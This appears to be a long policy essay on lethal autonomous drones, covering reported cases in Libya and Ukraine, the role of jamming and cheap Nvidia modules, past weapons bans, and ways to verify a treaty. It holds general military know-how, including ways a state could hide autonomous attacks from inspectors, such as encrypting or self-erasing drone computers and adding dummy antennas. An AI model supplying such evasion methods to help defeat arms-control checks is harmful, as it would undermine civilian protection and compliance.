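In March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government launched an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, reported that retreating soldiers and supply convoys had come under attack from uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition in the form of a quadcopter. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to their operators. Several publications concluded that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time.

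The panel established that Turkey had sent Kargu-2s to Libya in breach of the embargo. But the "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit the convoys, and a drone that can work without a link to an operator may still have been using one. The Verge, a technology site, took the panel's phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's soldiers, but in the full text it refers to air-defence systems on his side. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

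Specialists disagreed about how to read the passage. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reproduces The Verge's interviews with two of them. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones chose targets with machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way but that nobody knew whether it had, and he noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle. The manufacturer had advertised software that could respond to vehicles and people. After the panel's report, the company denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

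The case is better evidence of how weapons spread than of how they were used. The panel also listed a Harpy, an Israeli-made loitering munition that seeks out and attacks radars, but did not name who sent it. So at least two types of weapon with some ability to attack on their own seem to have reached a country under a UN arms embargo. That is a bad sign for a treaty. However, the panel traced the Kargu-2s to a government rather than a black market, which supports the view that restraining states would limit what other fighters can get.

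### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The most explicit claim that autonomous drones have killed soldiers comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In June 2026, he told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates to around mid-2024.

According to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the interview, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what the team called "Terminator" mode. They searched an assigned area and attacked whatever their software recognised as a target. The operators had no video and could not intervene. They later sent piloted drones, which found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck in the area.

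If this is accurate, people chose the area and the software, and nobody was in or on the loop after the switch. But nobody recorded the strikes, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* says Kokhanovskyy's statements are still the only evidence. The inspection could show that the soldiers were dead, but on a heavily contested front it couldn't easily show which weapon had killed them. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* adds that reports that the team had programmed the drones beforehand make it unclear whether the drones selected their own targets. That depends on whether the programming gave them only an area and a type of target, or the location of a known truck.

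Kokhanovskyy makes drones and was speaking at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy, so he had reasons to make Ukrainian technology sound advanced. But he was describing something his own government says it doesn't allow, which makes it less likely that he made the story up entirely. The story is plausible, but it hasn't been confirmed as a first.

### Two Russian drones

The evidence on the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is stronger because it includes hardware. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile network modems, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those intercepted that October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, but they did have a computer and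 software that could recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people. A drone built like this can't receive an order to stop, and it can attack a moving vehicle only if its software finds one.

CSIS is less convincing about how the drones behaved in flight. It reports that in May 2025, seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and attacked together, and it treats this as the drones' decision. But V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says it can't confirm this.

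The fourth case involves the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. The usual version has terminal guidance. On 6 July 2026, about six Molniyas flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men aged 41 and 48.

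Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, published on 24 August, and its reasons for thinking the drones flew without pilots. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Their computers were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object to attack. The specialists think the drone was looking for propane tanks.

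The claim that no one was flying the drones seems well supported, and Nvidia, the American chip company, identified its own computers from the newspaper's photographs. Whether the software chose the target is less certain. The photographs show parts from two other drones, not the one that killed the three people, and the investigators who examined the wreckage were all on the Ukrainian side. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) says only that the software "appeared" to select the target.

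It's also debatable whether the attack was fully autonomous. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, but McAuliffe describes the drone as partly autonomous. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there. If the station was the target and the software only picked the best spot, the attack was closer to terminal guidance without a pilot than to a drone searching for trucks along a road. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was an autonomous weapon by any definition.

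According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the three people died because the drone failed to clear the building on its approach, not because software mistook them for soldiers. A pilot with working video might have steered around the building or called off the attack. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of cutting the link than of the danger of software picking the wrong target, and people made the decision to send explosive drones to a petrol station in a city.

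### How jamming pushes armies towards onboard targeting

The Russian and Ukrainian armies jam radio signals so heavily that many piloted drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A pilot typically needs satellite navigation to reach the area, video to see the target and a control link to steer. Onboard software can replace all three. Some drones navigate without GPS by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). Terminal guidance then steers the drone on its final approach. McAuliffe reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank using terminal guidance after losing its link.

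Terminal guidance works only if the pilot sees a target before the link fails. If jamming begins 300 metres from a truck, the pilot has probably had time to mark it. If it begins five kilometres away, the pilot never sees the truck, and the army has to give up the attack, find a link that withstands the jamming, or let the software choose the target. Better jamming can therefore push an army from terminal guidance to autonomous weapons even if its commanders would rather keep choosing the targets. A drone without a link also has no signals that could reveal where the operator is.

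Armies have other ways to keep drones connected to their operators. Russia was the first to use drones with fibre-optic cables on a large scale, and in 2025 it began using networks in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Ukraine's Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km, communicates through the Starlink satellite service. But an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment said in an interview, summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, that a steep dive can break that connection even without jamming. The Hornet then relies on terminal guidance.

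Some attacks are harder to classify. In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle drones close to Russian air bases and said it had hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine, some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow a planned route and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. People had planned the attack, but by Ukraine's account, software made the final identification of the targets for these drones.

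Most figures on how well onboard guidance works and how common it is come from people with a stake in it. The 2024 estimate below is from GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI powered drones against Russia*, the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure is from its *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, and the Hornet figures are from Janes (2026), a defence publisher. The TFL-1 is a guidance module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells for other firms' drones.

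| Figure | Who gave it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 30–50% of piloted drones hit; 80% might with AI guidance | An unnamed Ukrainian official, in 2024 | An estimate and a prediction |
| Two to five times as many hits with the TFL-1 | The manufacturer | A sales claim |
| Tenfold rise in AI-guided hits during 2026, as of September | Ukraine's defence ministry | A number of hits, not a hit rate |
| Most strikes by more than 10,000 Hornets in three months of 2026 used AI guidance | A defence source speaking to Janes | The share for one model |
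| All Molniyas now in mass production have basic AI functions | CSIS | The share for one model |

The manufacturer's claim of a fivefold gain in hits can't apply to every unit. It is possible only for units that hit at most 20% of the time, since a unit already hitting 40% would have to reach 200%. The ministry's tenfold rise is also hard to interpret without the starting number, because a rise from 100 hits to 1,000 would matter far less in this war than one from 5,000 to 50,000. McAuliffe says that no reliable counts exist, but that AI-guided drones seem to be a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides have used. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told Resilience Media that the ministry wanted machine vision on "100%" of frontline drones.

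Even a modest improvement in hit rate would make terminal guidance attractive. A Ukrainian attack drone with the TFL-1 module costs $448, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. If the same drone cost $400 without the module and hit one time in five, each hit would cost $2,000. If the module only doubled the hit rate, each hit would cost $1,120. Ukraine also gives units that use these drones extra points, which they can exchange for equipment.

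These figures are about AI guidance in general, and none compares drones that choose their own targets with drones whose pilots choose them. The case for terminal guidance is strong even after discounting the sales claims, but it doesn't show that drones would hit more often if they chose their own targets.

### A $249 computer

The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were Nvidia Jetson Orins, small modules for robots and cameras. They start at $249, and Nvidia says it sells them to students, developers and startups. Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons: the V2U, the Molniya, an upgraded Shahed attack drone and a cruise missile.

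According to Tom's Hardware, American export controls cover the large AI chips used in data centres but not modules like Nvidia's Jetson. Nvidia says the Jetson isn't available in Russia, but that it can't track a product after selling it and that many resellers sell used ones. The Insider points out that the module in the cruise missile dated from March 2025, well after Western governments had imposed sweeping restrictions on exports to Russia. US officials have told Reuters that China and Hong Kong are major transshipment points for restricted technology, and the Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

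Price is not an obstacle. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025. At $249 each, modules for all of them would have cost about $550,000. Finding that many every month without attracting attention is harder, so controls could help there. Governments can watch for bulk orders, penalise resellers, and make the supply more expensive and less reliable. They can't realistically stop someone from buying a few dozen modules for a test, because universities and hobbyists buy the same ones.

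CSIS examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and other uncrewed systems and found that 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory came from US firms. China supplied less than 9% of all the components. This gives Washington some leverage, since Russia doesn't seem to have switched to Chinese processors. But Russia still gets American parts after years of sanctions, which suggests that the leverage is limited, and much tighter restrictions might make switching worthwhile.

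Software is even harder to control. The Missile Technology Control Regime restricts exports of missiles and drones by payload and range, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers exports of conventional arms and some civilian technology. Hindustan Times reports that neither international regime covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Adding them would have a limited effect, because Russian developers, according to CSIS, often adapt AI models that anyone can download.

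The Jetson is good evidence that a determined state can build autonomous weapons whatever exporters do, but that alone doesn't make a ban on the finished weapons unworkable.

### Other armies and armed groups

Outside Ukraine, the clearest examples of autonomous weapons are older ones, such as the Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for an air-defence radar to switch on, and its manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon. Israel's better-known recent AI systems, Lavender and The Gospel, reportedly propose targets for people to approve, which makes them decision-support systems. The Israeli military rejects that account and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

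In January 2026, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones that could plan their own routes under jamming. Nobody has independently verified this, and planning a route isn't the same as choosing a target. The US Air Force has ordered uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters and calls the first two semi-autonomous. One design has switched between two companies' software mid-flight, so an update could easily change what it does. None of this is evidence that China or the United States has used a weapon that hunts for vehicles or people by itself, but both are building aircraft and software that could make one easier to field.

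Manufacturers' claims are a poor guide to what armies have. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, began promoting AI-controlled swarms in 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. ZALA Aero, also Russian, has credited its upgraded Lancet with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike thought a person was probably steering the Lancet. In August 2025, the Snake Island Institute judged that Russian and Ukrainian systems still relied mainly on operators, despite Russian claims of swarms and full autonomy.

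None of the four documented cases involves an armed group acting without a state behind it. The Kargu-2s in Libya came from Turkey and supported a UN-backed government. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya in garage workshops, so people outside the arms industry can clearly get the necessary skills and materials. But mass production came only after the Russian state paid for it, which suggests that a small group might struggle to make large numbers.

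### Ukraine's rule and what its units do

Ukraine's defence ministry reportedly requires a person to identify and confirm each drone target, even though Ukraine has as strong a reason as any country to let drones choose their own. Kokhanovskyy said this rule was why nobody had used the Terminator mode on a large scale. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment that took no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in the loop and is careful to avoid civilian casualties.

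It's hard to tell what the rule prohibits. Small Wars Journal describes it as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, but the ministry promotes terminal guidance, so the ban must be narrower than that. UNITED24 Media reports both that the ministry's rules prohibit full autonomy and that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. In September 2026, the ministry said a human still makes the decision to strike. That could mean approving a strike on a particular truck, or only launching a drone into an area where trucks might be.

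Ukraine has also made exceptions. Fedorov said after leaving office that its forces had tested drones that chose their own targets in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment, and Meduza reports no known deaths. The Octopus interceptors are another exception. Apart from the test near Bakhmut, the known exceptions are for attacks on objects, which is roughly the limit the ICRC favours. It's unclear whether Ukraine chose this limit deliberately. Military equipment also often has soldiers in or near it.

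The rule may not last. Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it. In March 2026, the government let manufacturers train AI on combat footage to make drones more autonomous, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. In NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*, Fedorov argues that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible.

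In the same interview, he said drones now cause about 95% of Russian losses along the front. If that is roughly right, Ukraine has achieved it almost entirely with drones whose targets a person chose. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, also thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. He is an academic, not a drone commander, and his judgement could quickly become outdated if the software improves or jamming gets worse.

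This makes Ukraine's restraint difficult to interpret. The army may be keeping people in the loop because the rule requires it, or because pilots still get better results. If pilots are better, the army gives up little by following the rule, and the fact that the rule is still in place is almost no evidence of what Ukraine would do once software outperformed them.

### What would show that spread is unstoppable

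The V2U nearly proves the weakest claim, that someone will build autonomous weapons that hunt for ground targets. It also shows how quickly expert opinion can become outdated. Early in 2025, Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". According to Tom's Hardware, Russia had been using the V2U in combat since February of that year, though perhaps still with help from operators. By 2026, Bondar's research centre thought Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon.

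The evidence that leading armies will field such weapons as ordinary equipment is much weaker. It is strong only for Russia, and even there autonomous drones seem to be a small part of a huge arsenal. The Molniya could change this quickly, because Russia already makes it in large numbers and the self-targeting version seems to need little more than a cheap computer and different software.

There has never been a treaty on these weapons, so no case so far can show that a treaty would make no difference. Russia and Ukraine are also the wrong countries to generalise from, because they are fighting a long war under heavy jamming. A country at peace has far less reason to accept drones that nobody can call back.

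The spread of autonomous weapons would look almost unstoppable if Ukraine dropped its rule on human control and began mass-producing drones that hunt for people, because Ukraine says it wants to keep humans in control and would have found that it couldn't. The spread would look even harder to stop if armies with no war to fight and no jamming to overcome also mass-produced such drones, or if armed groups fielded them without help from a state.

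Good evidence of restraint would require an army to give up a military advantage. Suppose trials showed that, under jamming, drones choosing their own targets hit a valid target 60% of the time, and piloted drones only 30%. If Ukraine still required a person to confirm each target, and its units obeyed even while losing ground, the rule would clearly be restraining them. A government refusing to export a self-targeting mode, or punishing an officer who switched one on without permission, would be weaker evidence.

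## Whether weapons bans have held, and whether this one could be checked

There has never been a treaty on autonomous weapons, so predictions of what one would achieve have to draw on bans of other weapons. Opponents of a ban often cite the crossbow. Two popes prohibited its use against Christians, in 1097 and 1139, yet it was widely used by the end of the twelfth century. In 2013, Bloomberg's editors wrote that bans on specific weapons, such as military aircraft and submarines, had almost never been effective. The Duck of Minerva blog post *Resistance is Not Futile* (2013) disputed this. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) lists six internationally banned weapons: poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions.

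Neither list proves much, because each side has picked examples that support its case. Looking for what the successful bans have in common is a better test.

### What the comparative studies look for

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) examines which qualities make a weapon easy or hard to regulate. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve officer, found that states resist giving up weapons that reach enemies nothing else can reach. For example, flamethrowers and other incendiaries can reach inside bunkers, and they remain legal against soldiers despite the suffering they cause. He also considered how new a weapon is, how many armies have it, whether it could upset the balance of power, how notorious it is, and whether field hospitals can treat the wounds. States readily banned fragments that don't show up on x-rays, but have seldom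 banned weapons that cause ordinary bullet or shrapnel wounds.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, focused on outright bans. Her factors overlap with Watts's, but she also found that a ban is more likely to work if it is narrow and clear, and that its success depends on which states join as well as how many.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, combined these ideas into two questions. The first is whether states want restraint, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, including harm to civilians and the danger of setting off a war or an arms race. The second is whether restraint can work in practice, which depends on how clear the limits are, whether troops can obey them in battle, whether rivals can check compliance, and how many states have to take part.

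All of them treat military value as the most important factor, but other factors matter too. For example, gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim, yet most armies don't use it.

The studies also differ in what they count as success. Watts mostly asks whether states will accept a rule, so he cites early limits on aerial bombing as a sign that they can be willing to regulate new weapons. Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states held back, with or without a treaty, and count the same limits as short-lived or failed. Crootof requires both an agreed ban and an effect on how much states use the weapon.

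### Seven rules and what became of them

Most of the facts in this table come from Scharre and Lamberth.

| Weapon | Date and rule | Breaches and other use | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | 1899: none for five years; renewed in 1907 | Airships and aircraft bombed cities from 1914 | Technically in force, without effect |
| Automatic contact mines at sea | 1907: drifting mines must become harmless within an hour | Navies mined shipping lanes in both world wars | In force, but newer types of mine fall outside its wording |
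| Poison gas | 1925: no use in war; 1993: no possession either | Japan in China, Iraq and Iran in the 1980s, Syria before and after joining the 1993 treaty | Members have destroyed the stocks they declared; the ban mostly holds |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | 1936: warn the ship and save the crew first | All sides in the Second World War | Never repealed, but it collapsed in war |
| Blinding lasers | 1995: no lasers designed to blind permanently | No army had fielded them by 2022 | Holds |
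| Antipersonnel landmines | 1997: no use, production, stockpiling or transfer | Russia, a non-member, in Ukraine | 164 members in 2022; five have since left |
| Cluster munitions | 2008: no use, production, stockpiling or transfer | Non-members, including Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia | No member had used them by 2022; one has since left |

The balloon ban is weaker evidence that weapons bans are futile than it looks. Watts points out that France, Germany, Japan and Russia had accepted the 1899 ban but did not ratify its renewal. When a German airship bombed Liège in August 1914 and killed nine civilians, Germany was no longer bound by a balloon ban, although a separate rule protected undefended towns. The case shows that states may refuse to renew a limit once a technology looks useful, which is different from breaking a limit they still accept.

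The rule on sea mines is the closest precedent for limits on autonomous weapons, since a mine that explodes on contact selects its own target. Drifting mines had to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them, and negotiators now propose similar time limits for drones. The convention also prohibited laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole" object of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming another purpose. In 1939, Germany laid magnetic mines, which the rule didn't cover because it applied to contact mines.

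Germany had used a similar loophole in 1915. The 1899 declaration on gas banned only projectiles that spread it, so German troops at Ypres carried 5,730 canisters of chlorine to the front and opened them by hand. Germany called the attack legal, although it had already fired gas shells twice.

In the Second World War, the major powers all had chemical weapons but hardly used them in battle, even while destroying one another's cities. Scharre and Lamberth say this was partly because gas was not decisive and partly because the powers feared retaliation. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that "no gas" was a line nobody could misunderstand, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

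Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to limit their attacks on each other to military targets, but their bombers were too inaccurate to do this near cities. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way at night bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Germany launched the Blitz, and both sides abandoned these limits.

Obeying the submarine rule was close to suicidal, because a submarine had to surface to warn a merchant ship, which could then ram it, fire on it or radio its position to a warship. The submarine also had no room to take the ship's crew aboard. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on this, because Britain and the United States had also waged unrestricted submarine warfare.

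Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans generally work better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. This is a difficulty for the two-tier approach, because only its ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles a complete ban like "no gas". Its limits on area, duration and civilian presence resemble the rules on bombing and submarines. But engineers could build a 20-minute limit into a drone, so its crew, unlike a submarine's, wouldn't have to choose between obeying the rule and staying alive. That would help prevent violations in the middle of a battle, but it wouldn't stop a government from ordering the engineers to remove the limit.

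*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in a Yale law journal, draws the opposite conclusion from the record. It uses the 1996 rules for landmines to argue that China, Russia and the United States are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Scharre and Lamberth call the CCW's regulation of mines a miserable failure, citing more than 110 million mines in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. But armies laid those mines before the 1996 rules existed, so the figure is evidence against the weaker 1980 rules and doesn't show whether the later ones worked.

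### Five countries leave the landmine treaty

The landmine treaty used to be one of the best examples for supporters of a ban. Its members had destroyed more than 53 million mines by 2022, and even the United States, which is not a member, pledged in 2014 not to use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula.

Then several members decided they needed mines again. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. Every European Union country that borders Russia is now outside it. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Ukraine couldn't leave the landmine treaty because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is at war. It announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, though the treaty doesn't provide for suspension.

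Scharre and Lamberth noted that Finland and Ukraine were already suggesting withdrawal in 2014. They thought many countries had joined after the Cold War because they weren't using the weapons they gave up. Their older cases fit this explanation. Japan's rulers all but abolished firearms for 250 years, when they had no dangerous neighbours and little to fear at home. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the wealthy in 1523, but when he went to war with France in 1543, he let any male aged 16 or over have one.

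This supports the sceptics on an important point, because the countries that expect an invasion are also those most likely to want autonomous weapons. But the treaty has survived, with only five of its more than 160 members leaving, and Norway has stayed in despite its border with Russia. The treaty also had a lasting effect on the countries that left. Finland, for example, had destroyed about a million mines and has to replace any it wants to use. Members must also give six months' notice before leaving, which warns their neighbours.

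A ban on autonomous weapons would lose most of this protection if it allowed piloted drones with the same hardware. A country that left the ban would have nothing to rebuild and could reinstall the forbidden software on its drones in an afternoon.

### How autonomous weapons score

The two camps would score autonomous weapons very differently on the factors in these studies.

| Factor | A supporter of a treaty | A sceptic |
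|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest for weapons that hunt people, since piloted drones already do this well | High, because jamming can leave an army with no other way to hit moving targets |
| Horror | High, because a machine determines who dies | Low, because the wounds are the same and the software might spare more civilians |
| Clarity of the line | Good, if the rule is that no machine may target people | Poor, because autonomy comes in degrees and tanks have people in them |
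| Number of states needed | A few big producers, with smaller states following | Nearly all, because the parts are cheap and civilian |
| Ability to check | Good enough with records, inspections and intelligence | Poor, because software is invisible and can change overnight |

The sceptics have the better case on military value, at least where armies jam each other's radios. They also have the better case on the number of countries that would have to agree. About 40 countries possess armed drones, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), whereas the most complicated nuclear treaties needed only Washington and Moscow to agree.

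It is harder to judge how much horror autonomous weapons will provoke. By Watts's medical test, they should be hard to regulate, because a surgeon can't tell from a wound whether a person or a program chose the target. But people have objected to weapons for reasons other than the wounds they cause, and a few widely seen attacks on civilians could change governments' minds. Scharre and Lamberth point out that nobody fully understood the horror of gas until armies used it.

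How clear a ban is depends on how negotiators define the weapons it covers. The 2008 cluster munitions ban, which appears absolute, uses a definition that exempts munitions with a few heavy submunitions if, among other conditions, each one can detect and engage a single target. Australia had insisted on keeping artillery shells that release two sensor-fused anti-tank submunitions, which are autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. States therefore accepted a weapon's ability to find its own target as one of the features that made it more acceptable.

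Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before any army had fielded them. Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that this comparison ignores crucial differences. One difference is that the laser ban required armies to give up little. They can still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily, and according to Watts, the laser weapons then in development seem to have been mainly for use against optical sensors. Armies would give up much more under a ban on every autonomous weapon, and an intermediate amount under a ban on those that target people. Horowitz and Macdonald, who examined why the landmine campaign succeeded, also argue that many of the factors behind its success are different for autonomous weapons.

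When Watts applied his own criteria in 2016, he found mixed signs but thought states were unlikely to accept a meaningful treaty on autonomous weapons in the immediate future, especially because they were uncertain how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later there is still no treaty, as he predicted, but the reason may have changed, since armies now know much more about what the weapons could do for them.

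None of these scores deserves much confidence. Even if each of the five factors could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and the seven cases above cover at most seven. Scharre and Lamberth list just over 40 entries, but several are about the same weapon, and many are nuclear agreements from the Cold War. The researchers also drew their factors from these cases, so it is no surprise that the factors fit them.

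The choice of cases may make arms control look too successful, because it mostly leaves out weapons that nobody tried to restrict. Judgements about military value can also be circular. For example, gas looks ineffective partly because armies have seldom used it since 1918. Experts also disagree about how well the 1899 ban on expanding bullets has held. Scharre and Lamberth count it as largely successful in war, while Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, uses it to show how fragile the law is when enforcement is weak.

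### Two drones that look the same

A piloted drone and an autonomous one can differ only in their software, so an army could make its piloted drones autonomous by installing an update after inspectors leave.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), who support a ban, wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon has no autonomous option in its software. Inspectors would have to read all of the code, which no army would allow, and they could never be sure they had seen everything.

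But many rules survive without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of the bans on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments are invisible to x-rays, and blinding lasers. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since 1945 have required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty, since abandoned, on conventional forces in Europe. So a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody could check perfectly would not be unusual.

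That is only partly reassuring, because countries mostly had little to gain from cheating on the bans that lacked inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, is a warning, because the Soviet Union was building a huge secret programme when it joined. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI poses the same difficulty and that agreements without credible verification may do little for security. The paper also acknowledges that transparency can expose a country's weaknesses, which is why governments resist inspections.

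### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann's main remedy is to check attacks after they happen. The army would have to show that a person had ordered a particular attack, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove that a drone couldn't attack by itself.

Their scheme depends on a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. When an operator orders an attack, the control console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record secret. A sealed device on the console, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design is public, stores only the record's hash and the time.

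The console also sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which separately logs when the weapon fires. Inspectors periodically collect the codes from both boxes. If someone later alleges that a machine chose a target by itself, the inspectors can ask for the record of that attack. The record's hash has to match the stored one, and the operator's order has to come before the shot. Without a valid record, the army would be under suspicion.

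This would protect military secrets well, because inspectors would hold only meaningless strings of characters unless there was a dispute. It would also make a human decision hard to invent afterwards. But it couldn't show that the operator had thought about the decision, because a tired soldier who approved every box on the screen would still leave flawless records.

The scheme also works better for a large drone that fires missiles and comes home than for a small one that explodes on its target, because the explosion would destroy the second glass box and leave only the one on the console. Inspectors could still compare the number of drones lost with the number of attack records. If an army had lost 300 of its 1,000 registered drones but had only 240 attack records, the other 60 drones might have attacked without permission, but they might also have crashed or been lost to jamming. In a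 war that uses up millions of drones, such unexplained losses could hide many autonomous attacks.

Verification also depends on what the treaty requires. Gubrud and Altmann want a human decision for every attack, except in some defences against missiles and artillery where people are too slow. A two-tier treaty would let weapons attack some military objects without human approval. The sealed record would then have to contain the target profile, the area and the time limit, and inspectors would have to judge whether the drone had stayed within them.

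An army could also build drones without glass boxes and never register them. Sealed records are more useful for showing that an honest government complied than for helping inspectors catch one determined to cheat.

### Tests, visible features and wreckage

Gubrud and Altmann argue that cheating could be detected partly through a country's weapons tests, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive trials with the autonomous mode switched on, and these would be difficult to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they add inspections of factories, test sites and depots, along with each country's own intelligence. They expected these measures to be enough because they considered the military benefits of cheating "uncertain and hypothetical".

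The benefits look less hypothetical now, and tests are easier to hide during a war. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut is true, the test stayed out of the press for about two years, until he described it himself. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, and a programme with thousands of drones would leave more traces. But a developer can run much of the testing in simulation, or test the recognition software on a piloted drone that never acts on the software's output.

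Another approach is to regulate what inspectors can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban all small armed drones, however sophisticated their software. A good precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned whole classes of missile, not just those with nuclear warheads, because a missile is easier to identify than its warhead. The proposal made some sense in 2022, but Ukraine has since come to depend on small piloted drones for most of the losses it inflicts, and no army in its position would give them up.

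A more modest rule could require every armed drone that steers itself to have a working radio or cable link and a way to receive an order to stop. Inspectors could check for these parts, and investigators could look for them after an attack, as they did with the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia. A missing antenna doesn't prove that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. If the drone also carried a camera and a program with a list of objects to attack, there would be strong evidence that software chose the target.

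Investigators can examine wreckage without the accused government's cooperation. But a state that knows what they look for can encrypt the computer, make it erase itself or add a cheap dummy antenna. An explosion may also destroy the parts that matter, and the side that collects the wreckage usually has an interest in the result.

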